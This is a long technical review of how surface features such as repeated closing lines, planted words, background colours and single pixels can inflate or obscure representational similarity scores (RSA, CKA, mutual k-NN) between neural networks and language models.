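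The proof compares two networks. Network A contains two features. Network B contains the same two, but with $M$ identical copies of the first, and its next layer gives each copy $1/M$ of the original weight, so both networks compute the same function. But in B, the first feature counts $M$ times in every similarity between two inputs. If the two features produce equally strong and unrelated patterns of similarity, RSA between the networks falls from 1 to about 0.77 with ten copies, and approaches 0.71 as the number of copies grows. Adding redundant features of other kinds can lower it further. A linear regression from one network to the other isn't affected, because it can reweight the copies. The paper's correction for RSA is to reduce each network to its distinct features and, in the simplest version, count each one once.

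*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a related result for CKA. If one network has the same representation as another plus a lot of irrelevant noise, their CKA is at most on the order of $\sqrt{r/P}$, where $r$ is the number of dimensions the shared representation occupies and $P$ is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this upper bound is on the order of 0.1.

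In these results, "irrelevant" strictly means having no influence on the network's output. A closing line does influence a language model's output, since it changes which token is likely to come next. But the output only partly determines how much of the activations' variance the closing line accounts for. Two models could use it equally well for prediction while one gives it a variance of 30 and the other a variance of 3, which would lower their CKA.

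So a surface part raises the score if both models represent the same one and can lower it if they don't. Nguyen and colleagues found that a background colour dominated some layers of large image networks, and that the colour varied between networks that differed only in their random starting point. But the Twitter endings turned up in models from two companies.

### Why the same feature: predicting the next token

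Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token of a text. The model computes the dot product of the current token's final activation $h$ with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The earlier text can affect the prediction only through $h$.

If two texts call for the same next-token probabilities, a model can give both the same final activation $h$. Most models have far more vocabulary tokens than dimensions, so two different final activations almost always give different probabilities, and the model more or less has to use the same $h$ for both texts. Two pages that end with the same invitation to follow someone on Twitter have nearly the same continuations, so any good predictor, whoever trained it, will tend to give them similar final activations. This argument is exact only for identical probabilities and only for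 the final layer, but it requires no assumptions about the models' architecture or about shared data.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, prove a stronger version for a simplified model, in which training can move each context's activation freely. (A context is the text before the token to be predicted.) If the same *set* of tokens can follow two contexts, their activations converge to the same direction,

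$$\cos(h_j,h_{j'})\to 1$$

even if the tokens' frequencies differ. The proof also requires at least as many dimensions as vocabulary tokens and training that continues to its limit, neither of which holds for commercial models. In a test on a four-layer language model with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts from children's stories, the activations came out close to the predicted arrangement. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) proves something comparable for the vectors of single tokens: tokens that occur in the same contexts get the same vector, and tokens that occur in very different contexts stay apart.

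This is difficult to apply to long texts. An 800-token article almost never appears twice in the training data with different continuations, so each context has exactly one next token. Theory then predicts that all contexts with the same next token collapse to a single point, and that these points are all equally far apart. The activations would retain nothing about the content except what can be inferred from the next token, but language models' activations plainly contain more than that.

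Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis studied the puzzle with invented languages in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026). In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs consists of an identification number, a colour word and a shape word, and the correct next token names the combination, such as red circle. A red circle and a red square share a colour but have different next tokens. The researchers compared the activations with two ideal tables of similarities, one based on shared attributes and one based only on whether the next token is the same.

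Early in training, after about 30 passes through the data, the activations followed the attributes, in some models almost perfectly. By 10,000 passes they had moved towards the pattern in which only the next token counts, especially in the larger models. The activations changed in the same order with two more complicated languages, though traces of the attributes remained to the end in the most complicated one. Zhao and colleagues leave open how far the result applies to commercial models, which see most of their training text only once or a few times.

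Pages with the same closing line would probably end up close together in either phase, since they share both their last words and their likely next token. Sharing a subject would not bring pages together as strongly, because the subject no longer helps predict the next token after the closing line.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated their measurements at each layer. The arrangement by next token was generally strongest in the later layers, which are closest to the output. The arrangement by attributes was less regular. In the simplest language it could persist in early and middle layers, while in the other two the later layers often showed both arrangements.

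This matches the web-text results only in part. It fits the random strings, which the late layers of every model grouped by their final characters. A string that ends in "Uc" has no correct continuation, but a model trained on ordinary text will still make similar predictions after any string with that ending. It fits the ice-climbing article less well, because Wolfram and Schein noticed the Twitter endings in lower layers rather than near the top, where the next token should matter most.

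One way to reconcile the two is that middle layers represent the phrase itself and upper layers represent what is likely to follow it, which may be the same for pages with different endings. Both models would then make similar next-token predictions for the ice-climbing article and the texts near it in their upper layers. Comparing the probabilities that the models assign after each text would test this directly, but Wolfram and Schein don't report them.

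*LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem as it affects vectors used for search. Its example is a pair of sentences, one about a company merger and one about a patient's operation, which both end with somebody announcing that the merger or operation is done. Just before the last word, the same few words could plausibly come next in both, so the two activations may be close even though the sentences have little else in common.

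Zhang and colleagues also tested how well activations carry content from one part of a text to another, by cutting long documents in two and using mean-pooled activations to find each second half from the first. Retrieval worked best in the earliest layers, then declined sharply and recovered only in part. They take this as evidence that activations encode information for the next prediction more than the text's overall meaning. But the two halves of a document also share vocabulary and format, so the success in the earliest layers may come from surface properties, which weakens this evidence.

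### Why the same feature: overlapping training data

The other explanation is that the models' training data contain the same boilerplate. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba all used parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A closing line that a website repeats on every page would very likely be in every developer's sample, even if no two samples shared a page.

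Li and colleagues trained pairs of small models with the same architecture and varied how many training examples the two had in common, from none to all. The figures below come from straight lines they fitted to the CKA scores.

| Models and test data | CKA with no shared examples | CKA with all examples shared |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Image classifiers, TinyImageNet photographs | 0.49 | 0.61 |
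| Small language models trained on Shakespeare, tested on Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| The same language models, tested on Wikipedia text | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Scores tend to be higher when there is more overlap, though those for the language models scatter widely around the line. For a third type of network, which compresses and reconstructs images, CKA was about 0.99 regardless of the overlap.

The left-hand column matters more than the increase, because two language models with no training passages in common already reached 0.80. Both had learned from Shakespeare, so their data had the same vocabulary and style. For boilerplate, this suggests that the number of identical pages in two training sets is the wrong measure, since two models could learn the same closing line from different pages.

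Li and colleagues then kept the data fixed and varied the task. They made pictures that each contain a coloured shape and a digit, and trained both networks of a pair on the same pictures. When one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, the fitted CKA was about 0.01. When both learned to name the shape, the digit and the colour, it was about 0.65. So identical data are not enough to make two networks alike. The task determines which features of the data they come to represent, and language models share a task almost by definition.

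In another experiment, the researchers varied task and data together. They trained pairs of language models on mixtures of up to three collections, such as children's stories, code and textbooks, and varied how many collections the two models shared. As the models shared more collections, their fitted CKA on text from collections that neither had trained on rose from 0.58 to about 1.0. CIFAR-100 was an exception among the image classifiers. Networks that had more of its classes in common were less similar on those photographs, with CKA falling from 0.76 to 0.65.

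The study reports the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was 0.36 for shared data, 0.57 for shared tasks and 0.75 for both. These values come from different models and datasets, so they support only a rough ranking.

These experiments don't show that the models share a representation of boilerplate. Li and colleagues didn't vary the boilerplate or examine which features produced the similarity scores, and they relied mainly on CKA, which a single large component can dominate. Their models were also far smaller than commercial ones. The experiments do make the two explanations look complementary, because shared data expose every model to the same closing lines, and representing those lines helps each model predict the next token.

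### Whether a predictive feature can be a confounder

If the agreement arises this way, one can object to calling it an artefact. A model that places the ice-climbing page next to other pages with the Twitter ending has organised the texts correctly for its task. Fan and colleagues similarly argue that incidental signals such as source or language are common in embedding models' training data and help with the training objective. Two models that agree on such a signal have both learned something true about text. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis describes a shared *statistical* model of reality, which would include regularities such as website templates.

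Even if the shared ending is useful to the models, it can still mislead somebody who asks whether two models organise subject matter in the same way. If the ending produces the match between their neighbour lists, the lists would match even if the models treated ice climbing and Swedish court cases in completely different ways. The ending's usefulness makes this worse, because a useful feature is more likely to be prominent in both models. The hypothesis is also supposed to be about the world that produces the texts, and a closing line is a property of the texts themselves.

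Defining meaning through prediction is a reasonable way to close the gap for a sentence in the middle of an article, but not for a whole web page. Zhang and colleagues do something like this when they approximate the meaning of a sentence by the range of texts that could follow it. For whole pages, this definition would give an article on ice climbing and a quiz about a baking programme nearly the same meaning once both had invited the reader to Twitter, because similar texts could follow them.

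The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on where in the text the researcher takes the activation. In the middle of a sentence, grouping texts by next token often groups them by meaning too. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a sentence about what San Francisco is famous for, which "skyscrapers" or "beaches" could complete but "sun" could not. Other contexts with the same possible completions are likely to be about related things. At the end of a web page, grouping by next token no longer groups texts by meaning, and last-token reading takes every activation from there. Mean pooling averages over hundreds of positions where the subject still affects the next word. If the next-token explanation is right, cutting the same 2,048 pages off mid-article and still reading only the last token should make the neighbour lists noticeably more topical.

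## Experiments that plant or remove a surface feature

Pages with the same closing line often come from the same website, so they may also share a template, a typical length and a range of subjects. An experimenter can separate the effect of one feature from the others by adding it to inputs at random, or by removing the inputs that have it. Most of the experiments below predate 2025, and most used image networks or small networks trained on artificial data. The experiment closest to the Twitter endings used a large language model.

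### Random words at the end of a prompt

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested methods meant to extract a language model's knowledge from its activations instead of its answers. For each film review, the researcher writes two prompts, called a contrast pair. One ends by stating that the review is positive and the other that it is negative, so one of the two statements must be true. The methods then look for a pattern in the activations that separates true from false, without using labels.

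The standard method already corrects for one surface feature, the last word of the prompt. Half of the prompts end in "positive" and half in "negative". This difference would otherwise stand out in the activations, so researchers first subtract each half's average activation from the activations in that half.

Farquhar and colleagues added another surface feature. They ended both prompts in each pair with the word "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. They ran the prompts through Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and took activations from layer 30 of 80. One method subtracts the two activations in each pair and sorts the reviews along the first principal component of the differences. Another, k-means, looks for two clusters. Without the added words, both methods recovered the sentiment of the reviews well. With the words,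 their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and both methods sorted the reviews by "Banana" and "Shed" instead.

Each review got its added word at random, so no other property of the reviews can explain the split. This makes the experiment much better evidence of cause than the Twitter endings. The added word replaced sentiment as the most prominent difference between the reviews, but the model had not lost the sentiment. In a plot of the first three principal components, the reviews still separate by sentiment, though less than they do by the added word.

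The simple sum of content and surface parts described earlier also doesn't fully explain the effect. If "Banana" had added the same vector to both activations in a pair, the subtraction would have removed nearly all of that vector. The added word must therefore have changed how the activations reflected the label before it.

A third method, contrast-consistent search, was designed to avoid this kind of distraction. It trains a probe, a small classifier that turns an activation into a probability $p$ that the statement is true. If $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the two prompts in a pair, the probe minimises

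$$\left[p(x^+)-\left(1-p(x^-)\right)\right]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

summed over all pairs. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. The hope was that few things besides knowledge would meet both conditions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the reviews meets them. Let $h$ be 1 for reviews with "Banana" and 0 for the others. A probe with $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$ makes both terms zero, whatever the reviews say.

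The formula therefore can't determine which property the probe picks up. Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 probes on the same activations, each from different random starting values. Many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, while others did not.

They concede that a feature this drastic is unlikely in a real dataset. That is reasonable for the curated question sets they had in mind, but web text can contain similar features. A court report might end with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter, which is also a fixed closing phrase unrelated to the text before it.

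Their next experiments used less artificial features. In one, each prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was either positive or negative, with the opinion again chosen at random. Although this sentence came before the end of the prompt, the methods still mostly recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the activations may reflect only whether the prompt contains the same word twice ("positive" or "negative") or each word once, which would be an even more superficial feature than an opinion.

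In another experiment, the prompts explained, with examples, that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but included no explicit opinion about the text in question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes matched Alice's answers on those texts, while the two simpler methods mostly recovered the correct topic. The planted feature was stronger when it consisted of particular words than when the model had to infer it.

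These results all concern what dominates the activations within a single model. Farquhar and colleagues report similar results for other models, but they didn't measure how similar the models' activations were to each other. One could do so by running two models on the reviews with and without the added words. By the calculations in the previous section, a word that splits the collection in half should raise CKA and affect mutual k-NN much less.

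### A background colour in large image networks

Removing the inputs that have a feature tests whether it already dominates in ordinary data, whereas planting a feature shows only that it can. Nguyen and colleagues removed inputs to explain a pattern in ResNets, a common type of image network. When a network was very deep or wide for the amount of training data, long runs of consecutive layers had almost identical activations, as measured by CKA. The researchers called this pattern block structure because each run appears as a solid square in an affinity matrix of the network against itself.

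In the layers of a block, the first principal component explains most of the variance. Nguyen and colleagues found that most test images had values close to zero along that component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one network trained on small photographs, these extreme images all had blue backgrounds, while in a network trained on microscope pictures of tissue, they had clear pink backgrounds.

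The researchers then tested the role of these images in two ways:

- They left the 10% most extreme images out of the comparison. The block disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.
- They made pictures of a single colour by copying the top left pixel of an image over its whole area. A solid blue picture produced even larger activations in the first network than the blue-background photograph it came from, while solid white and solid green pictures didn't.

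So the background colour is enough to produce the large activations, even with no object in the picture, and the block depends on the images with that background colour.

So few images can matter so much because variance grows with the square of activation length. Suppose 1% of the images have activations ten times as long as the rest, all pointing in one direction. This 1% contributes about $0.01\times 10^2=1$ to the variance, as much as the other 99% together. CKA then squares the variances (see the formula in the previous section).

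Cosine similarity ignores the length of activation vectors, so extreme images distort it less, but they can still distort it. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a version of CKA based on cosine similarity, the extreme images now formed a group, very similar to one another and unlike everything else. The group contained 14 of the 128 sampled images in one network and 2 in another. Leaving the extreme images out removed the blocks in this version too. A neighbour-list score should be affected less, because a group of 2 in 128 can directly change only the lists of those 2 images and occasional places in others.

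The blocks are also relevant to Wolfram and Schein's argument from depth. In these image networks, one colour dominated a long run of layers, and the result was a uniform square instead of a diagonal. However, this result comes from comparing a network with itself.

Between networks, the colour made activations look less alike, which is the opposite of what people worry the Twitter endings do. Networks that differed only in their random starting point ended up with different colours, for example blue in one and white in another. Their activations were highly dissimilar, particularly in the layers that belonged to blocks.

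Nguyen and colleagues then added a training penalty for any layer whose first principal component explained more than 20% of the variance. The blocks disappeared, and corresponding layers of different networks became more alike. Accuracy at sorting photographs into 100 classes rose by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points in the four networks they tested. A dominant surface feature had apparently been hiding agreement between the networks, and they could do their task without that feature being dominant. The penalty may have altered other things as well, so this comparison is weaker evidence than removing images while leaving the network unchanged.

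Image networks disagree about a background colour, while two language models agree about a Twitter ending. One likely reason is that a background colour is only loosely related to an image's class, so little in the training favours one colour over another, whereas a closing line strongly limits the next token in every language model's training data. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether language models, which train on far larger and more varied data, have anything like their extreme images.

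### Easy features and hard ones

The blue and white networks differed by chance, but some features take up more of the activations for systematic reasons. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures in which they controlled an object's shape, texture and colour independently. When two of these features predicted the correct label equally well, the networks mainly learned one, favouring colour over shape and shape over texture. The features ranked in the same order by how easily a simple classifier could recover them from untrained networks.

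Networks don't always rely most on the feature that best predicts the label. In an experiment on strings of ones and zeros, a hard-to-compute feature matched the label 90% of the time. Networks relied more on an easier feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

Their comparison of networks by RSA produced a result that matters for any claim about convergence:

| Two networks that were both | Average RSA |
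|---|---|
| trained to name textures | 0.408 |
| trained to name shapes | 0.624 |
| untrained | 0.619 |

The untrained networks had random weights, so their agreement of 0.619 can only come from the pictures and from what the networks' designs have in common. It is as high as the agreement between two networks trained on shape, and much higher than that between two trained on texture. A fairly high score therefore doesn't require any learning, at least for image networks.

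In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition between features by training small networks to predict two features of a string of 32 ones and zeros through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. Training continued until the networks predicted both perfectly on new strings, so the two features mattered equally to the task.

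In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one around 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the same results for neuroscientists. CKA squares these shares if each feature occupies a single direction and two networks share both, so the easy feature would contribute about 100 times as much to the score as the hard one. Two networks could therefore represent the hard feature in completely different ways with little effect on the score.

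Lampinen and colleagues found two main reasons for the gap. Networks learn easy features earlier, and what they learn earlier tends to keep more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other reason is that a hard feature can be computed in several different ways, as with the rule "X or Y but not both":

| X, Y | Correct output | Network A computes "X or Y" and "X and Y" | Network B computes "X but not Y" and "Y but not X" |
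|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The last two columns are the activations of two invented networks, A and B. Each network needs only one more simple step to get the correct output from its activations. But A gives the two middle inputs identical activations and keeps the first and last far apart, while B does the reverse. The correlation between their distances is −0.79, so by RSA they would be close to opposites, even though they compute the same function. Networks have much less room to differ in this way when the feature is a single digit.

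Together these effects can reverse the expected ranking of similarity. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks that had each learned two features. Two networks that had both learned a pair of odd-or-even rules looked less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only simple features. Cosine distance and ordinary distance gave much the same pattern.

Hermann and Lampinen had earlier found that a shared easy feature can inflate measured similarity. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone, even though the second network couldn't do the hard task. The same could happen with web text if a closing line acts as the easy feature and an article's subject as the hard one. The experimenters knew exactly what each network could compute, so their result is direct evidence that such inflation is possible.

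Frequency matters too. A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, even though the networks learned both perfectly. Boilerplate is probably both easy and frequent.

But networks do not always represent the most superficial feature most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, to report several properties of artificial English sentences. In the part that reads the sentence, sentence structure, which is hardly a surface feature, accounted for the most variance. Near the output, the identities of particular nouns accounted for the largest shares, far more than whether a noun was singular or plural. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that features with many possible values account for more variance there. ResNets trained on pictures of single objects represented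 shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. Under some combinations of training settings, small networks could even represent the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one.

The share of variance a feature explains is also a poor guide to whether a network uses it. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse a trained network's answers about either feature, without affecting its answers about the other, by changing its activations along that feature's direction. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one. So even if a closing line explained most of the distances between texts, the network could still fully represent and use their content.

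### A pixel that gives away the answer

In all these cases, two networks look alike because they represent the same easy feature. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can also get a high similarity score while relying on entirely different features.

They started with an ordinary image network that sorts photographs into ten categories, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, and measured how far apart its activations placed the categories. Then they made new versions of the photographs, altering one pixel in each. The pixel's position was the same for every photograph in a category, so it revealed the category. In one version, they chose the ten positions so that categories far apart in the ordinary network also had pixels far apart in the picture. In another, the distances between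 pixels were unrelated to the network's distances, and in a third, categories far apart in the network had pixels close together.

Networks trained on the altered pictures learned to use the pixel and nothing else. They classified new pictures perfectly when the pixel was there and were near chance when it wasn't. The ordinary network performed equally well either way. Dujmović and colleagues then used RSA to compare each pixel network with the ordinary one:

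| Test pictures | Where the pixels were | RSA with the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Without the pixel | Any of the three arrangements | Low |
| With the pixel | Distances match the ordinary network's | About as high as between two ordinary networks |
| With the pixel | Distances unrelated or reversed | Much lower |

Under RSA, a network that uses one pixel therefore looked like a network that recognises objects. All three kinds of pixel network worked the same way, and whether they showed this resemblance depended only on how the pixels were arranged. RSA compares distances without measuring what they are based on.

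However, a match like this would rarely arise by accident. The researchers searched for pixel positions until the match with the ordinary network's distances exceeded 0.9, and they computed RSA on only 50 pictures, the five most typical of each category.

Another of their experiments partly answers this objection. They used 92 pictures for which other researchers had recorded activity in the human visual cortex, and this time they placed the pixels without looking at the recordings, following only an obvious hierarchy of categories. Pixels for living things were closer to one another than to those for objects, and pixels for faces were close together. Networks that relied on these pixels matched the brain recordings as well as a network trained normally on natural images. The match was significantly worse when the pixels were placed randomly. So a superficial feature can produce a match just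 by following the same broad categories as the content, without being tailored to the recordings.

Web text could easily meet this condition. Suppose one model groups articles by subject and another groups them by page template. Sports sites often have templates similar to those of other sports sites, and the same is true of local newspapers and cooking blogs. The models would therefore agree on many pairs of texts, even though the second model ignored subject. A researcher who erased the template information from the first model would find its geometry unchanged, and might wrongly conclude that templates had nothing to do with the agreement.

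Dujmović and colleagues consider a possible defence of RSA that resembles Wolfram and Schein's defence of agreement on surface features. On some philosophical views, a representation *is* a set of similarities, so two systems with the same distances represent things alike by definition. They reply that the score still changes with the test pictures. The same two networks were nearly as similar as possible when the pictures contained the pixel and quite dissimilar when they didn't, so under this definition, whether the networks represent things alike depends on which pictures are used.

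The simplest example shows the same thing without any training. One system judges similarity by the distance between points on a plane, and the other by the angle between them from the origin. With two clusters of points centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), the systems agree closely, because the clusters are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin. With clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), the same two systems don't agree closely, because the clusters are still far apart but lie in the same direction.

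Dujmović and colleagues say that none of this shows whether such confounders account for published results. They recommend removing suspected confounders from existing datasets one at a time and checking how much the scores change. A later paper, *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026), concerns symmetry in the test stimuli.

### Planted shortcuts in language models

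In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of design to language models as part of a benchmark for 24 similarity measures. They added artificial features to texts that could indicate the correct label, then trained models to classify the texts. For one group of models, the feature always matched the correct label. For another it was random, and for the others it matched in a fixed percentage of the texts. Each group contained five models with different random seeds. The language models included BERT, ALBERT and the more recent SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

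All the models then processed the same test texts, to which the researchers had added the features at random. Because the assignment was random, a model that relies on the planted feature should cluster the test texts by that feature, while a model that learned to read the texts should cluster them by content. A measure passes if it rates models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. Klabunde and colleagues applied the measures, which include CKA, RSA and a neighbour-list score, to the activation of one token (the final one in SmolLM2) and to mean-pooled activations.

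The benchmark treats reliance on the planted feature as a real difference between models that a good measure should detect. By that standard, two models that both rely on the feature are alike, and a high similarity score between them is correct rather than inflated.

The design could help settle how much last-token reading contributes to the problem, because it plants the same feature and reads the same models in both ways. One important difference from the comparison on web text is that these models were trained to classify texts containing the planted feature, whereas Llama and Gemma learned to predict text in general.

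### From planted features to web text

Only Farquhar and colleagues' experiment planted a feature that was absent from the model's training. "Banana" and "Shed" did not indicate the answer, and there was no particular reason for Chinchilla to separate film reviews by them. The experiment makes it fairly likely that an ordinary closing line, common in a language model's training data, can dominate the activations of texts that end with it.

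How much this adds to a similarity score depends partly on how many texts have such an ending. Every prompt in that experiment ended with one of two words, but only some web pages end with boilerplate. No text can contribute more than its share to mutual k-NN, so closing lines alone could produce a score of 0.4, the value for which Wolfram and Schein calculated the odds, only if they shaped the neighbour lists of at least 40% of the texts. Counting the pages with repeated endings would be an easy way to check whether that is possible.

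This limit doesn't apply to CKA, since 1% of the images were enough to create a block in one of Nguyen and colleagues' networks. The count also doesn't help with length, format or language, because every text has these and they could affect every neighbour list in the collection.

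## Experiments that keep the meaning and change the surface

A researcher can replace nearly the whole surface of a text and keep its meaning by paraphrasing it, translating it or writing it in another alphabet. If the activations are still similar when the texts have no wording in common, shared wording can't fully explain the similarity. A drop in similarity is harder to interpret, because paraphrasing and translating also change the meaning a little.

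Most of these experiments use only one model, so they show what most strongly shapes the geometry of that model's activations. Testing whether surface properties inflate the similarity between models requires giving the original texts to one model and the changed versions to another, as Wolfram and Schein did with English and German books.

### One sentence in two scripts

Serbian readers use the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets interchangeably, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) started with 30 English sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne machine-translated them all into Serbian and wrote each translation in both scripts, so the words in the two versions have no tokens in common.

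Karne ran the sentences through five of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and took the last token's activation at three or four layers of each. Karne then passed each activation through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few patterns ("features") from a large set. This gave a list of active features for each activation. The overlap between two sentences is the number of features active for both, divided by the number active for at least one.

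| Pair of Serbian sentences | All five models | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, same script | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated sentences, different scripts | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

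On average, changing the alphabet altered the features less than changing the wording, but this is clear only in the three models with 4 billion parameters or more. In the smallest model, a sentence had almost as much in common with an unrelated sentence in its own script as with itself in the other script.

Karne doesn't mention punctuation, and a full stop is the same in both scripts. But if every sentence ended with one, the full stops would raise the overlap of unrelated sentences too, so they can't explain the gap between 0.65 and 0.21 in the largest model.

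A more serious alternative is that the larger models have learned the spelling rule. If their early layers map Cyrillic words onto Latin ones, later layers receive nearly the same input for both scripts, and the overlap shows little about meaning. Karne argues against memorisation by noting that a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other rarely occur together in training data, yet overlap by 0.47. This is evidence against the model having memorised sentence pairs, but a model could learn a spelling rule without seeing those pairs.

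### Separating sentence structure from meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, varied form and meaning separately. They started with about 2,100 English sentences of 6 to 10 words, in 96 grammatical templates. Each sentence had a "syntax twin" with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Most sentences also had a paraphrase with a different structure, and all had translations into six languages.

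To compare two sets of activations, $A$ and $B$, the researchers used the information imbalance. For each of $N$ sentences, they found its nearest neighbour in $A$ and looked up how far down the list of neighbours the corresponding sentence came in $B$:

$$\Delta(A\to B)\approx\frac{2}{N}\times\text{average rank in }B$$

$\Delta$ is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours match and about 1 if the two sets are unrelated. The similarity score is 1 minus the average of $\Delta$ in the two directions.

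When the researchers joined the last six tokens' activations end to end in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the similarity between sentences and their syntax twins was above 0.7 at every layer. Form alone can therefore produce a high score, even in a very large model. Some of this similarity may be due to length, since twins have the same number of words.

The similarity between sentences and their paraphrases depended much more on depth. It was low in the early layers, highest in the middle layers and lower again in the last. Qwen2-7b showed a similar pattern, but in Gemma3-12b the similarity peaked much earlier and then dipped.

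The researchers then tried to remove each component. Averaging the activations of other sentences with the same template gives a vector $c$ that should reflect the template and little else. Averaging a sentence's translations gives a corresponding vector for its meaning. They removed the part of the activation $x$ that points along $c$:

$$x' = x-\frac{x\cdot c}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c$$

Removing a sentence's own template vector greatly reduced its similarity to its twin. Removing its own meaning vector reduced its similarity to its paraphrase, most strongly in the middle layers. Vectors from other sentences generally had less effect.

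Removing meaning left the similarity between sentences with the same syntax but different meanings largely intact, but removing the syntactic template also lowered the similarity between paraphrases. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni suggest that structure contributes to meaning, for example through whether a noun comes before or after the verb.

A search test gave a different result. With unaltered activations, the correct paraphrase was among a sentence's three closest matches 85% of the time. Removing the meaning vector lowered this to 66%, but removing the template vector raised it to 90%. In this test, sentence structure had obscured some of the similarity in meaning.

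The two vectors together accounted for at most about 40% of an activation's squared length in the middle layers. The rest could include aspects of form and meaning that a simple average misses, as well as properties unrelated to either.

Joining the tokens' activations end to end preserves word order, which made similarity in structure easier to detect, while averaging them discards the order and made similarity in meaning easier to detect. In informal tests, using only the last token's activations gave similar patterns but a weaker signal.

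### Translations and captions

The preference for several tokens comes from Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*. They gave DeepSeek-V3 sentences of 40 to 80 tokens from novels, along with their translations. They left out the last two tokens of every sentence because these were consistently punctuation, such as a full stop and a closing quotation mark, and would have introduced "trivial similarities". Anyone who uses the last token's activations to represent a whole sentence will run into this smaller version of the Twitter problem.

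For English and Italian, the researchers compared three ways of representing a sentence. The mutual k-NN score peaked in the central layers for all three, at roughly 0.1 for the last remaining token, 0.2 for the last 20 tokens joined end to end, and 0.4 for the average of those 20. At the final layer, the score for the last token was only 0.03. The researchers conclude that meaning is spread over many tokens.

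The next-token explanation predicts the low score at the final layer, since an English sentence and its Italian translation are followed by different words. The high score for the twenty-token average is more ambiguous. Twenty tokens are more likely than one to include a character's name, and sentences that name the same character could be neighbours in both languages just because they share that name.

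Comparing captions with the photographs they describe avoids some of these problems, because the photographs have no words or punctuation. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3's activations for captions with the activations of a vision model, DinoV2, for the photographs. The lowest information imbalance was about 0.10 from text to pictures and 0.30 in the other direction. For another vision model, image-gpt-large, the figures were about 0.40 and 0.60.

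An imbalance of 0.10 means that a caption's nearest neighbour ranks, on average, about 5% of the way down the corresponding list of photographs. The closing lines of texts can't produce this result, but agreement on broad categories, such as dogs or beaches, might. The result therefore doesn't show that the models make the same fine distinctions.

### Giving the two versions to different models

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues also compared two language models directly, giving Llama3-8b English sentences and DeepSeek-V3 their Hungarian translations. The models' central layers predicted each other's neighbours best. Their first layers did so very poorly, although they had agreed very closely when both models processed the same English text.

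This comparison is especially useful because it uses the same two models throughout. In the first layers, most of the agreement on identical text seems to depend on the tokens, while in the central layers a good part of it remains after translation. But the evidence comes from one pair of models and one pair of languages, and the sentences again came from novels.

Wu and Khosla also tested paraphrases across pairs of models, using 750 generated sentences and, as before, mean pooling. They measured the distance between sentences $i$ and $j$ in the first model, and between sentence $i$ and a changed version of sentence $j$ in the second. The second model therefore still receives the original sentences as $i$, but the changed version of $j$ may lack any wording that $i$ and $j$ shared.

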